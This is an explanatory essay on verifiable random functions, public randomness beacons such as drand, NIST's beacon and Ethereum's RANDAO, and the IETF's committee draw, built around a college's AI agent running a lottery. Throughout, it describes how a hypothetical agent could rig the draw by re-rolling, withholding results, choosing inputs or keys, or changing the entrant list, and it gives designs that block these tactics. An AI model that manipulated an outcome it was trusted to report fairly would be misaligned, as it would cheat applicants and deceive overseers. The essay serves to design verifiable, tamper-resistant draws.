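Anyone can check an output because verification needs no secret. A VRF must also provide uniqueness and pseudorandomness. Uniqueness means that nobody, including the key holder, can feasibly find valid proofs for two different outputs under the same public key and input. Pseudorandomness means that someone who has neither the secret key nor the proof can't tell the output from a random value, even after seeing outputs and proofs for many other inputs of their choosing.

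### The elliptic-curve version

In this setting, an elliptic curve is a finite set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Adding a point *B* to itself *x* times gives the point *xB*. A computer can do this quickly even if *x* has 77 digits, but can't feasibly find *x* from *B* and *xB*. The secret key is a number *x*, and the public key is *Y* = *xB*, where *B* is a fixed point that everyone knows.

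To evaluate the function, the agent does the following:

1. It hashes the input to a point on the curve, *H*.
2. It multiplies *H* by the secret key to get a point called gamma, Γ = *xH*.
3. It proves that the number linking *H* to Γ is the same as the one linking *B* to *Y*.
4. It hashes Γ to get the output.

On a toy curve where 11*B* = 0, any multiplier of *B* can be reduced to its remainder after dividing by 11. If the secret key is 6 and the input hashes to *H* = 8*B*, then *Y* = 6*B* and Γ = 6*H* = 48*B* = 4*B*. On a real curve, people see only the points' coordinates, so multipliers like 6 and 8 stay hidden.

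The 8 has to stay hidden from everyone, because anybody who knew it could multiply the public key by 8 to get 48*B, which is Γ, without the secret key. The first step therefore hashes the input directly to a point. In the simplest method, the agent hashes the input together with a counter and checks whether the result is the coordinate of a point on the curve. If not, it raises the counter and tries again, which takes two attempts on average.

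For the proof, the agent needs a one-time secret number *k*, say 4. It computes *kB* = 4*B* and *kH* = 32*B* = 10*B*, then hashes these two points together with *Y*, *H* and Γ to get a number *c*, say 5. It then computes *s* = *k* + *cx* = 4 + 30 = 34, which reduces to 1 modulo 11. The proof consists of Γ, *c* and *s*.

Applicant 9 computes *H* from the input and then works out two points:

- *sB* − *cY* = 1*B* − 30*B* = −29*B* = 4*B*
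- *sH* − *c*Γ = 8*B* − 20*B* = −12*B* = 10*B*

These are the same points that the agent computed from *k*. Applicant 9 hashes them with *Y*, *H* and Γ, gets *c* = 5 again and accepts the proof. Applicant 9 never learns *x*, because *k* masks it in *s*.

If the agent had used a different key to make Γ, only one value of *c* would make both points correct. But *c* is a hash of those points, so the agent has to choose them before it knows *c*. In the real scheme *c* has 128 bits, so a cheating agent has one chance in 2¹²⁸ at each attempt.

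Anyone who learned *k* could subtract it from *s*, divide by *c* and recover the secret key. In Goldberg and colleagues' version, the agent computes *k* from the secret key and *H*, so it doesn't need a new random number for each proof. On P-256, one of the two curves they specify, the proof is 81 bytes and the output is 32.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Anyone can compute a plain hash, so if the college used the hash of "course lottery, autumn 2026" as the seed, every applicant could work out the winners as soon as they heard the rule. With a VRF, only the agent could compute the seed. Goldberg and colleagues' main example uses this property to protect private lists. Outsiders can test guesses against a list of hashed names on their own, but if the server stores VRF outputs instead, they have to query the server for each guess.

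Like a VRF, an ordinary signature takes a secret key to make and only the public key to check. But many signature schemes allow more than one valid signature on the same message. ECDSA, for example, uses a new random number for each signature. If the college used the hash of an ECDSA signature as its seed, the agent could keep signing the same message until the hash favoured applicant 4, and each signature would pass verification. Some schemes allow only one valid signature per message, and hashing such a signature gives a VRF. Goldberg and colleagues' other construction does this with RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring.

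A commitment fixes a value that its owner chose freely, whereas the holder of a VRF key doesn't choose the output. The public key acts rather like a commitment, because it fixes the output for every possible input. One key can therefore serve thousands of draws, while a casino must commit to a new seed each time it reveals the old one. Unlike a commitment, a VRF proof doesn't hide its input, because anyone who has the proof can test guesses until one passes verification.

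### One output per input

If the agent's public key and the input for the draw are public and fixed, the agent gets the same output every time it runs the function, so re-rolling achieves nothing. It can't produce a valid proof for any other output. Applicant 9 can use the proof to verify the output, then rerun the fixed rule that turns it into three winners.

Innocent retries after a failed tool call also become harmless, because they return the same value.

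The guarantee holds only for a fixed key and input, so an agent that can change either can draw again. Even changing "course lottery" to "Course lottery" in the input gives an unrelated output.

### When the agent holds the key

An AI agent's key can't be in the transcript, because the user could read it and compute every future result. The key could be stored in the software around the model, like the hidden number in Commit-Score-Reveal. The operator can usually read it there, so a dishonest operator could do anything with the key that a dishonest agent could.

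Pseudorandomness gives no protection against the key holder, who can compute the output. If the input is known a week before the draw, an agent holding the key will know the winning numbers a week early, as Eddie Tipton did, and can tell a friend which entry position to take. Chainlink's *VRF Security Considerations* tells developers to stop accepting bets or other inputs before they request the random number. The VRF input must also include something nobody could know while entries were open, or the agent could compute the result without waiting for the request. The agent will still learn the winners a little before everyone else, which matters if outsiders are betting on the result.

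The agent can also compute the output, dislike it and report a technical fault. If the college then holds a new draw with a new input, the agent gains as much as it would from a private redraw. Chainlink forbids developers to allow re-requests or cancellations. According to an older version of its guidance, the service provider could otherwise withhold a result it disliked and wait for a better one. This rule removes the incentive to withhold a result but can leave the college with no winners. Another solution is to use threshold signatures, which divide the key among several parties so that enough of them can produce the output without the agent.

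Uniqueness allows only one valid output for each key and input, but an agent can make a new key in a fraction of a second. If it can announce its key after it knows the input, it can generate keys until one gives a place to an applicant it favors. To prevent this, Chainlink (2020) describes registering the public key before any request. That precaution fails if the input is predictable, because the agent can test keys against a future input and register the one whose output it prefers.

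Goldberg and colleagues therefore define a further property, unpredictability under malicious key generation, which means that if nobody could have predicted the input, the output looks random no matter how the key was made. The elliptic-curve version has this property as long as the verifier rejects a few degenerate public keys. With a secret key of zero, for example, Γ would be the zero point for every input, so every draw would have the same output.

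The RSA version lacks this property, and a dishonestly made RSA key might allow several valid outputs for one input. Goldberg and colleagues say that applications needing protection against dishonest key generation must not use the RSA version unmodified. That would rule it out for any intermediary that makes its own key and has to prove its honesty to others.

Finally, an agent that writes the input can try different wordings until it finds one that favours applicant 4. The input therefore has to follow a fixed rule and include a value the agent doesn't control. Chainlink uses a counter and data from a block that doesn't yet exist at the time of the request. Dedaub's *Chainlink VRF V2 Audit* (2021) proposes letting the client also supply a random seed. To bias the result, someone would then have to compromise both the VRF key and the client's source of randomness. This wouldn't help if the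 agent were both the client and the key holder.

### How Algorand chooses block proposers

On a blockchain, someone has to propose each block, the next batch of transactions in the shared record. If everyone knew the proposer in advance, an attacker could bribe them or knock their computer offline. Gilad, Hemo, Micali and colleagues designed Algorand to avoid this (*Algorand: Scaling Byzantine Agreements for Cryptocurrencies*, 2017). Each user privately checks with their own VRF key whether they have been selected, and those selected reveal themselves by publishing a block.

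Each round has a public seed. Every user applies their VRF to the seed and the name of the role, here block proposer, and reads the output as a fraction between 0 and 1. A fixed rule turns the fraction into how many of that user's currency units have won. Every unit in the system has the same chance of winning, set so that about 26 units win on average.

For example, if there are a million units and a user owns 1,000, that user wins 0.026 units per round on average. A fraction below about 0.974 means none of the user's units has won, and a higher fraction nearly always means exactly one has. Splitting the money among several accounts doesn't improve the user's chances, because each unit's chance stays the same.

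The winners send out their blocks with the VRF proofs. Everyone else checks each proof against the sender's public key and balance, uses the VRF outputs to rank the blocks, and keeps the highest-ranked one. With 26 winners expected, the chance of having none is about five in a trillion.

Users in this scheme hold their own keys, so the design has to limit how they can use them. The seed and role fix the input, so users can't change it. They have to choose their keys well before the seed exists, which stops them from generating keys until one wins. If a winner stays silent, they lose their turn and another winner's block goes through.

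In Algorand, the seed for the next round is the proposer's VRF output on the current seed and the round number. The proposer can't choose this value but can compute it before publishing the block. A proposer who dislikes it can hold the block back, and another winner's block will supply a different seed. The protocol therefore still has a limited form of the last-revealer problem.

### Chainlink's request-and-proof service

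Chainlink computes VRF outputs for smart contracts that need random numbers. Its service handled 10.5 million requests in 2022, according to Gorman, Hanzlik and colleagues in *VRaaS* (2024). Their analysis and Chainlink's *Subscription Method* describe the process:

1. The operator of the service generates a VRF key and registers the public key on the blockchain.
2. A lottery contract closes its entries and sends a request to a coordinator contract. The request names the key, how many random numbers the lottery wants and how many blocks the service should wait.
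3. The coordinator gives the request a number from a counter, publishes it and stores a hash of its details.
4. The service, which runs outside the blockchain, waits for the specified number of blocks. Then it evaluates the VRF on a hash that combines the request's details with the hash of the block containing the request.
5. The service sends the output and proof to the coordinator.
6. The coordinator checks the proof and passes the random numbers to the lottery contract.

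The counter gives every request a different input, even if a lottery sends the same request twice. The block's hash doesn't exist until the block is complete, so neither the lottery nor the service can compute the result when the lottery makes its request.

Block producers could change the output by rewriting recent history to move the request to another block. But they can't see either output without the VRF key, so Chainlink compares this to re-rolling dice without being able to predict the roll. Waiting for more blocks makes rewriting more expensive.

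This protection disappears if a block producer has the key. Anyone with the key can compute the output for any block hash, so a block producer who colluded with the operator could discard blocks that led to unwelcome results, and every published proof would still be valid. In 2020 Chainlink wrote that even a compromised node could not manipulate its results, because the proof would fail. Dedaub's auditors called this inaccurate, since the VRF becomes "a mere deterministic pseudo-random generator" to anyone with the key.

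The size of the advantage depends on the producer's share of blocks. Suppose it makes a third of them and wants one of two equally likely results. The next block gives the wanted result half the time. One time in six, the block belongs to the producer and gives the wrong result, so the producer discards it and the process starts again. If *p* is the producer's overall chance of success, then *p* = 1/2 + *p*/6, which makes *p* 60 per cent. Chainlink's 2020 article gives a figure of two-thirds for a similar example in which a contract uses the block hash directly, but a producer would need to make half of all blocks to reach that figure.

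Dedaub examined version 2 of the service. Version 2.5 replaced it in November 2024, according to Chainlink's *Get a Random Number [v1]*. The new request format still has no field for a client's own seed, and the service still computes its result from the block hash and a counter, so Dedaub's argument appears to apply to version 2.5 too. The current documentation makes the narrower claim that no "single entity" can manipulate the results. Chainlink's suggested uses include assigning judges to cases.

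### When a network computes the function

On the Internet Computer, a blockchain that hosts applications, no single party holds the VRF key. ICP's *Verifiable randomness* explains that the network's computers evaluate the function together once per round, and that a minority of them can't predict or steer the output. An application that requests randomness receives 32 bytes that depend on the next round's output, so nobody knows them at the time of the request.

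This protects the application's users from the network but not from the application. The documentation warns that an application can learn the random number and react to it before showing users the outcome. A dishonest lottery application could then reorder its entrant list or change the rule for picking a winner. ICP recommends that the application commit to its parameters before it requests the number, then reveal both together.

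If the college's agent used this service, it could first publish a hash of the entrant list and the rule. Applicant 9 would then know that the agent had not moved any names after seeing the number. But without a public record of its requests, the agent might still have asked for several numbers and shown only one.

### Flaws in deployed services

Gorman and colleagues proved that a service of this kind generally needs two public records, one of the request and one of the answer. If the request isn't public, a client can send two and use whichever answer it likes. If the answer isn't public, the client can deny receiving it and ask again. The only exception they allow is a system that ties every request to a verified identity. An agent that privately queries an honest VRF service could therefore re-roll as easily as one with its own random number generator.

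They also found weaknesses in four deployed services, all in the procedures around the random numbers:

- Pyth let clients see the result before anyone published it. A client could abandon a result it disliked, which is the last-revealer problem again.
- Algorand runs a randomness service for applications, separate from its choice of block proposers. Its values are available only for a limited time. If an application uses a later value when the right one has expired, a user can delay on purpose to get a new result.
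- Band refused to answer two requests from the same contract with the same client seed. An attacker could copy the seed from somebody's pending request, get in first and block it.
- DIA's contract code used the random output incorrectly.

Some of these problems may not have been fixed. Gorman and colleagues told Algorand, DIA and Band about them in January 2024 and gave them at least four months before publishing. They write that Algorand and DIA "had responded to resolve the issues", but don't describe any changes or mention testing them. They report no fix from Band and don't list Pyth among the teams they contacted.

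Five of the seven researchers work for Supra, which sells a competing service. They conclude that Supra's and Chainlink's designs are secure. Their affiliation is a reason to seek an independent opinion on that conclusion, but it matters less for the attacks, which anyone can check by following the steps.

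## Public randomness beacons

A randomness beacon is a public service that publishes fresh random values at regular times for everyone to use, whether or not anybody has a draw planned. It takes no requests, unlike a VRF service, whose clients have to ask for a random number and so can ask twice or deny that an answer arrived.

Michael Rabin, one of the inventors of VRFs, described a public randomness beacon in *Transaction Protection by Beacons* (1983). He wanted to let two people sign a contract by electronic mail when neither would sign first. In outline, they agree on a number in the beacon's range, say 1 to 100, and each sends the other a signed message that is binding only if the beacon emits that number next. If another number comes up, they repeat the exchange. Someone who takes the other's message and sends nothing back gains only if the agreed number comes up next, which happens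 one time in a hundred.

An agent that uses a public beacon learns the random value at the same time as everyone else and can't delay it or get a different one, whereas an agent with a VRF key learns the result first and decides when to publish it. Because beacon values are public, they can't serve as the hidden number in a guessing game, and NIST warns against using its beacon's values as secret keys.

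Applicant 9 now has to trust whoever runs the beacon. Beacons differ in how many people would have to cheat to compromise them and in what those people could achieve.

### NIST's beacon

The simplest beacon has a single operator. NIST built its prototype beacon in 2013 and upgraded it in 2018, according to NIST (2020). The cryptographer Ron Rivest had suggested that a public source of randomness would help people audit voting machines. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* also proposes using a beacon to assign court cases to judges and choose officials for financial audits.

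Each minute, the NIST beacon publishes a value, called a pulse, that combines random bits from at least two separate generators, one of which detects photons. The signature and the chain of hashes show that NIST published a value and has not changed it since, but not how NIST produced it. Whoever controls the machine could read a value before its release, or generate a thousand values and publish the one they prefer. In his 2025 talk, Bonneau says beacons with one operator have "No verifiability whatsoever". That is fair about what happens before publication, but too harsh about the published record, which anyone can check.

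The NIST format lets users spread this trust across operators. Each pulse contains a commitment to the random value that the beacon will contribute to the next one. If two organisations run such beacons, the college can wait for both commitments, then hash the two revealed values together. In this two-party commit-reveal protocol, one honest operator is enough to make the result unpredictable, but an operator that dislikes the result can still withhold its value.

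NIST's randomness beacon has never left its trial stage. On the beacon's page, NIST labels it "Version 2.0 Beta" and describes it as a work in progress. NIST planned to publish the final version of the beacon's format in 2022, but a NIST page last updated in February 2025 still listed only a draft.

The NIST beacon was still running in September 2026, though with a fault. *PQC Evidence Records* (Alhemeiri, 2026), a proposal to the internet's standards body, describes software that ties digital records to NIST pulses. On 5 September the software found that live pulses named a new signing certificate but carried signatures that matched neither the new key nor the old one. This is one developer's observation, and the most likely cause is a botched change of keys. But an applicant who checked a pulse that day could not have told a clerical error from a forgery. Alhemeiri's software rejects any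 pulse that fails the check.

### What a Bell test certifies

The University of Colorado Randomness Beacon (CURBy) is meant to provide evidence of how its numbers were generated. Its quantum service, CURBy-Q, gets its randomness from a Bell test experiment that NIST runs in Boulder.

A game shows how such a test works. Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms. A referee sends each a random bit, 0 or 1, and each must reply at once with a bit of their own. They win if their replies match, except when both received a 1, in which case the replies must differ.

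If Alice and Bob fix their answers in advance, they can win at most three of the four cases. To win the first three, Alice's answer to 0 must match both of Bob's answers, so his two answers must be the same. Her answer to 1 must match Bob's answer to 0, so it also matches his answer to 1, but in that fourth case their answers have to differ.

Players who follow a fixed plan win at most 75 per cent of the time. Players who measure entangled particles, whose properties are linked even when far apart, can win about 85 per cent. If two devices that cannot communicate keep winning more than 75 per cent of rounds, at least some of their answers did not exist before the questions arrived. Nobody, including whoever built the devices, could have known those answers in advance.

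*Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) uses a more elaborate statistical test on the same principle. A laser and a crystal produce pairs of entangled photons, which travel by optical fibre to two stations about 110 metres apart. At each station a random number generator picks one of two ways to measure the photon. The stations record their results within about 260 nanoseconds, but light takes about 370 to travel between them, so neither result can depend on the other station's choice.

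The experiment runs 250,000 trials a second for a minute. Most of the raw results are predictable, so each trial adds little randomness. Collecting the 820 bits of unpredictability that the procedure needs took 10.8 seconds on average, or about 3,300 trials per bit. A program called an extractor then uses a separate random seed to condense the data into 512 bits that are almost perfectly uniform. Kavuri and colleagues put the error in this guarantee at no more than 2⁻⁶⁴.

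The certificate of unpredictability assumes that nothing travels faster than light, that the stations choose their measurements independently of the devices, that the researchers have measured the times and distances correctly, and that the recording equipment is secure and works correctly. Palfree (2024), who helped to build the system, therefore overstates the guarantee in a slide that says the unpredictability is certain "regardless of the experimental setup".

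The last of these assumptions matters most for applicant 9. A computer that knows both questions can win the game every time, so a dishonest laboratory could fabricate convincing results without running the experiment. NIST therefore describes Bell tests as giving "internal assurance" to the people who operate the experiment, who can rule out a faulty or rigged device. Outsiders still have to trust that the experiment took place as reported.

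### What traceability adds

CURBy-Q divides the work so that no single organisation controls the output. The other parties are NIST and drand, a beacon with many operators. Each run has five steps:

1. The university publishes a request that fixes the statistical test, the number of trials and the length of the output.
2. NIST runs the experiment, publishes a hash of the data and sends the data privately to the university.
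3. The university checks whether the data contain enough unpredictability. If they don't, it publishes an error.
4. If they do, it publishes a commitment to use the next drand value as the extractor's seed.
5. When that value appears, the university runs the extractor and publishes the 512 bits.

The order prevents re-rolling. If the university could pick the seed itself, it could try seeds until the output suited it, and NIST could do the same with its data if it could change the data after learning the seed.

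Twine records the order of events. Each process keeps its own chain of hashed entries and regularly copies the latest hashes from the others. To backdate an entry, someone would have to rewrite every chain that had copied a later hash. This protection depends on different people keeping the chains. Four of the five main chains run on the university's machines and the fifth at NIST, and several of the researchers belong to both institutions, so drand is more convincing as an independent party.

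The service went live on 26 October 2023 and succeeded in 7,434 of its first 7,454 runs, or 99.7 per cent. Software errors in the equipment that records arrival times caused most of the failures. A run normally took 3.5 to 5.5 minutes. The experiment was available for only about 17 hours a day because the refrigerators that cool its detectors have to be recharged. A request made during recharging took about seven hours. One refrigerator fault lasted about 40 hours, and a power cut interrupted the service on 5 December.

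These delays make it hard to predict when a particular value will appear. CURBy also has a conventional beacon that publishes every 60 seconds and mixes in the quantum values. NIST suggests CURBy for public lotteries, audits and jury selection.

### How drand makes a key that nobody holds

The League of Entropy, a group of more than twenty organisations, runs drand. Its founders include the internet company Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL and the University of Chile. According to Bonneau, drand launched in 2019 and in March 2025 had 20 computers, called nodes, any 11 of which could together produce a value. It published 256 random bits every 30 seconds.

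The nodes share one signing key that none of them has ever seen. They create it by distributed key generation, in which each participant deals out pieces of its own secret. Suppose Bob, Carol and Dave want a key that any two of them can use. Each picks a secret and a step, then deals out pieces modulo 23 as Alice did in the earlier secret-sharing example, adding one step to the secret for Bob, two for Carol and three for Dave.

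| Dealer | Secret | Step | Piece for Bob | Piece for Carol | Piece for Dave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 7 | 5 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Carol | 3 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 15 |
| Dave | 10 | 2 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Total, modulo 23 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 19 | 7 |

Each person adds up the pieces they received and keeps the total, which is their share of the key. The key is 20, the sum of the three secrets. Nobody knows the key, because nobody has seen all three secrets, but any two of the shares 8, 19 and 7 determine it.

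In the real protocol, dealers also publish commitments to the numbers behind their pieces, so each recipient can check their piece and complain if it is bad. The protocol excludes any dealer who doesn't answer a complaint with a correct piece.

drand's *Security Model* lists some assumptions behind this setup. Fewer than half the participants may be dishonest, and everyone trusts one coordinator to compile the list of participants correctly. A dishonest participant can slightly skew which key comes out. drand believes this does no harm to the signatures, but notes that nobody has strictly proved it for the kind it uses.

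### Signing the round number

A new round begins every 30 seconds, and the nodes sign its number with a threshold signature, which requires a set minimum number of key holders. Each node hashes the round number to a point *H* on an elliptic curve, as in the VRF, then multiplies *H* by its key share and publishes the result.

In the toy example, Carol publishes 19*H* and Dave publishes 7*H*. Anyone can compute 3 × 19*H* − 2 × 7*H* = 43*H*, which equals 20*H* because multiples of 23*H* are zero. If Bob and Carol sign instead, the calculation is 2 × 8*H* − 19*H* = −3*H*, which is also 20*H*. The multipliers depend only on who took part. Every pair gets the signature that the full key would have produced, without anyone assembling the key. The round's random value is the hash of this signature.

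The nodes publish the public key *S* = 20*G*, where *G* is a fixed point that everyone knows, so that outsiders can check the signature. The check uses a pairing, a function *e* of two points for which *e*(*aP*, *bQ*) = *e*(*P*, *Q*)*ᵃᵇ*. Applicant 9 tests whether a claimed signature *σ* satisfies *e*(*σ*, *G*) = *e*(*H*, *S*). The genuine signature, 20*H*, passes because *e*(20*H*, *G*) = *e*(*H*, *G*)²⁰ = *e*(*H*, 20*G*). Cloudflare's *Randomness Generation* gives this equation correctly, but drand's *Cryptography* uses one node's key in place of the group's key.

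Applicant 9 can check the signature with only the round number and the group's public key. The signature can come from drand's website, a mirror or the agent, because a false one would fail the check.

On some of drand's networks, the nodes sign the round number together with the previous signature, so each value depends on all earlier ones. On others, they sign only the round number, so a user can check a round without fetching the one before it.

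### What a coalition of drand operators could do

Each round has only one valid signature, as with a VRF, so even all 20 operators acting together could not produce a different value. Any 11 of them, however, could combine their shares and compute every future value for as long as the key stayed in use, giving them the same advance knowledge as an agent that holds a VRF key. The published values would still be genuine, so nobody else would notice.

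drand tries to prevent this by resharing, in which the nodes generate new shares of the same key. An intruder who has stolen five shares has to start again after a resharing, because old shares don't combine with new ones. But resharing comes too late once somebody has collected 11 shares from the same period, because those 11 give them the key itself, and the key doesn't change. The same is true if 11 former operators kept their old shares.

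The number of conspirators needed to bias the beacon grows by about one for every two new members, and only if the League raises the threshold, although the League writes that each new member makes bias exponentially harder. The members' independence matters more than their number. Of the partners the League lists, eight are wholly or partly in the United States and six are in Switzerland, so no single government could compel 11 of them if each runs no more than one node.

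A smaller group could delay a value. If ten nodes go offline, the other ten can't sign, and the beacon halts. An attacker who runs one node and knocks out nine others can privately add the eleventh partial signature to the ten that the remaining honest nodes send out. The attacker then knows the value and decides when everyone else will learn it. Delay doesn't change the value, because the nodes get the same signature when enough of them return and sign that round.

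### Ethereum's RANDAO

Ethereum gets its randomness from the people who run the blockchain. It divides time into slots of 12 seconds and groups 32 slots into an epoch. In each slot, one participant may propose a block, and their chance of being selected is proportional to their stake, the money they have locked up as a deposit.

RANDAO is a running random value that the proposers update. Each proposer signs the epoch's number, hashes the signature and combines the hash with the running value by XOR. XOR compares two binary numbers digit by digit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Each proposer has only one valid signature per epoch, so it can't choose what to contribute. It can skip its slot and contribute nothing, but it then loses the reward for that block.

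Suppose one company has the last two slots of an epoch. The running value is 0110, and the company's two contributions would be 1010 and 0011. If it skips both slots, the value stays at 0110. Proposing only in the first gives 1100, proposing only in the second gives 0101, and proposing in both gives 1111. The company can work out all four values before it decides. With the last *k* slots, it can propose or skip in each one, so it has 2ᵏ possible values to choose from. The slots have to be an unbroken run at the end, because a later honest proposer would add a contribution that the company can't predict.

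The value at the end of an epoch selects the proposers for the epoch after next, so a proposer who manipulates it can win more slots. Alpturer and Weinberg (2024) calculated the most that anyone could gain this way, assuming that all other proposers are honest.

| Share of all stake | Share of blocks if honest | Share of blocks with the best manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5.048% |
| 10% | 10% | 10.19% |
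| 20% | 20% | 20.68% |

These figures come from a model, not from observations of proposers. The gains are small because a manipulator rarely holds several final slots in a row. A manipulator with 20 per cent of the stake holds the last two slots in only 4 per cent of epochs.

Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026), in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, drop the assumption that every block is worth the same. Proposers also earn money by choosing and ordering transactions. If a proposer skips a slot, some of that income passes to the next block, so skipping costs less when the manipulator also has the next slot. Some trades are also worth more to somebody who controls several blocks in a row. In their model, both effects increase the incentive to manipulate. They describe the versions with several blocks as stylised, and note that skipped slots are too rare on Ethereum to measure how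 much income carries over. Longer epochs reduce the gain from manipulation, and large enough penalties for skipping slots near the end of an epoch would make honest proposing the best strategy.

The small percentages in the table would be a poor guide for the college because they measure how many extra blocks a manipulator wins over a long period, whereas a lottery uses the value once. If the college took its seed from RANDAO at the end of a given epoch, whoever had the last slot could choose between two draws, the same advantage as one private redraw. A manipulator who favoured applicant 4 could raise that applicant's chance of a place from 15 per cent to 48 per cent with the last two slots, or to 73 per cent with the last three, and would lose only the skipped blocks. Penalties based on block income might not deter somebody with a large bet on the lottery, for the same reason that deposits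 fail when nobody knows what the result is worth.

### Comparing the designs

Bonneau compares beacons by how many participants it takes to predict, manipulate or block the output. The college could use the same comparison to see whom it would have to trust.

| Beacon | Who could know a value early | Who could influence it | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | whoever controls NIST's machine | the same | the same |
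| CURBy-Q | the university, once the drand value is out | NIST or the university, by withholding a result | NIST, the university or a drand outage |
| drand | any 11 of the 20 operators | nobody, once the key exists | any 10 operators |
| RANDAO | whoever has the last slots | the same, by skipping | no single proposer, since a skipped slot leaves the old value in place |

drand looks the best of these for a lottery, since a cheat needs 11 accomplices and even then can only predict. Bonneau recommends this kind of design when most operators are honest and the group is stable. If most might be dishonest, he recommends beacons that use delay functions. Few such beacons are in service. The Chia blockchain has used one since 2021.

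### Naming a future round

A beacon helps an intermediary prove its honesty only if the intermediary says in advance which value it will use. Under its specification, drand counts rounds from a fixed, published time, so anyone can calculate the number of a future round. At 30 seconds a round, the one due 24 hours from now is 2,880 rounds ahead.

The college's agent could tell all applicants on Monday that entries close at noon on Friday and that it will use the drand round due at 12:10 that day. The message would give the round number, the network's public key and the rule for choosing three winners from the value. At 12:10 every applicant can fetch the value, check the signature and find the winners without the agent's help. The agent has no key to protect and cannot redraw the value, so retrying a failed tool call is harmless, as it is with a VRF.

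As with a VRF request, the round has to come after entries close. A gap of ten minutes is generous. According to drand, someone who intercepts the nodes' messages might get a value early by at most half the round-trip time between nodes. drand also advises users to go by the round number instead of the clock.

The agent must also name the round before its value exists. Otherwise it could choose 4, 11 and 17 first, then search Friday's 2,880 rounds for one that gives exactly those numbers. Each round has a 1 in 1,140 chance of matching, which makes it 92 per cent likely that at least one would, and applicant 9's check of that round would still succeed.

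Naming the round before entries close gives better evidence, because all twenty applicants then have a dated copy of the announcement. The agent could also name it after entries close, as long as the beacon had not yet published the value, but then the only record might be the agent's own, which it could have backdated.

CURBy-Q itself applies this rule each time it commits to the next drand value, which it did about 186 times a day in its first weeks.

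### What can still go wrong

If an outage keeps the named value from appearing and the announcement has no rule for that case, the agent has to choose again which value to use. It might switch to NIST's beacon, whose value for 12:10 is already public, or wait for a later round. Either option may be reasonable, but the agent can work out some of the results before it chooses.

With drand, waiting for the named round is the safest fallback, because the key has already determined its value. Switching to another round after ten minutes would help the attacker who holds the eleventh signature. That attacker could see the value at 12:10 and withhold it if a friend had lost, forcing a second draw. With NIST's beacon, waiting is less useful, since the machine may never have produced a pulse for the missing minute. If NIST's service has no pulse for the requested time, it returns the next closest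 one, and an applicant who didn't compare the time stamps could miss the substitution.

The agent can also leave itself a choice by identifying the round vaguely. "The drand value at noon" doesn't identify a round, because drand runs several networks with different keys, and a message sent at noon may fall on either side of a boundary between rounds. It could also send half the applicants one round number and half another, or announce five draws and later describe four as tests. Applicants can catch this only by comparing messages.

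Naming a future round doesn't protect against someone who can predict or choose its value. If the agent had the help of 11 drand operators and knew the entrant list, it could compute next week's values, find a round in which applicant 4 wins, and announce that round as if it had been chosen fairly. A corrupt employee with access to NIST's machine could choose the value on the day of the draw.

The college can make this harder by hashing values from two beacons together, but the order matters. Bonneau warns that the last protocol in such a combination can subvert the others. If NIST's pulse came after drand's value, somebody inside NIST could try pulses until the combined result suited them. If the pulse comes first and the drand round a minute later, that person has to choose a pulse without knowing the drand value, and the 11 drand operators can't predict the pulse. Cheating would then require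 help from both groups, but an outage at either service would delay the draw.

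## What lotteries, allocations, audits and games need besides a random number

Even if the college's agent names its drand round properly and everyone can fetch the value, the agent still needs an entrant list, a rule that turns the value into names, and a policy on when to draw again to pick winners. If the agent can change any of these after the value is out, it can influence who wins.

An agent that can change the list of applicants after seeing the random number can change who wins. Suppose the number is 137, and the rule is to divide it by the number of applicants and take the remainder. With 20 applicants the remainder is 17, so applicant 17 gets a place. If the agent then rules that applicant 20 was never eligible, it divides by 19 and applicant 4 gets the place instead. If it also removes applicant 19, it divides by 18 and applicant 11 does. All three calculations are correct, so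 checking the arithmetic would not reveal that the agent had changed the list.

### How the IETF draws its committee

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a published procedure that deals with all three. Every year it chooses ten volunteers by lot for its nominating committee (NomCom), which proposes candidates for the IETF's leadership. For three years in the 1990s a member of the clergy drew the names from a container, and the next year the chair's spouse did it. The IETF then switched to a calculation that anyone can repeat. Eastlake (2004) describes the version still in use in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (RFC 3797). He writes that the method is meant to protect the person who runs the draw from suspicion as much as it protects the IETF.

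The draw of July 2026, whose working appears in the IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026), went like this:

1. Volunteering closed on 30 June, and the chair published the final list, which had 168 names.
2. The chair named four lottery draws that had not yet taken place, in New Zealand, the United States, Europe and Western Australia.
3. After the draws, the chair sorted each lottery's numbers from smallest to largest, put a full stop after each number and a slash after each lottery, and joined everything into one string. The New Zealand part was 10.15.21.22.26.37.40./
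4. A program hashed the string with a counter, set to zero, at both ends. It divided the hash by 168, which left 20, and added 1. Number 21 on the list therefore had the first seat.
5. The program raised the counter by one, hashed again and divided by 167, because 167 names remained. It carried on in this way, and the third hash gave position 88 among the remaining names. Two people above that position had already gone, so the seat went to number 90 on the original list.
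6. The chair announced the result and gave everyone a week to challenge it.

The details in step 3 prevent disputes. Newspapers sometimes print lottery numbers in the order of the draw and sometimes in numerical order, so two honest people could copy them in different orders and get different committees.

There are about 2⁵² ways to choose a committee of 10 people from 168, so a seed needs about 52 random bits for every committee to be possible. Powerball, the main US lottery, supplies about 30, which is one reason to use several lotteries. Eastlake recommends using only three or four sources, because each extra one could be late or ambiguous. He also wants the last source to supply a lot of the randomness because, as with combined beacons, someone who could influence it might otherwise steer the result.

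Step 4 hashes with MD5, which cryptographers no longer trust because they can construct two inputs with the same hash. That does no harm here, since nobody chooses the lottery numbers. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2024) proposed a replacement based on SHA-256, but the draft expired, and the 2026 draw still used MD5.

### The bias from taking a remainder

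Dividing a random number and taking the remainder can favour the names at the top of a list. If the college's agent divided a random byte (a number from 0 to 255) by 20, the 256 possible values would make 12 complete runs of 20 with 16 left over, so the remainders 0 to 15 would each come from 13 values and the remainders 16 to 19 from only 12. After adding 1, as the IETF does, applicants 1 to 16 would each have a 5.08 per cent chance of coming first, and applicants 17 to 20 would each have a 4.69 per cent chance.

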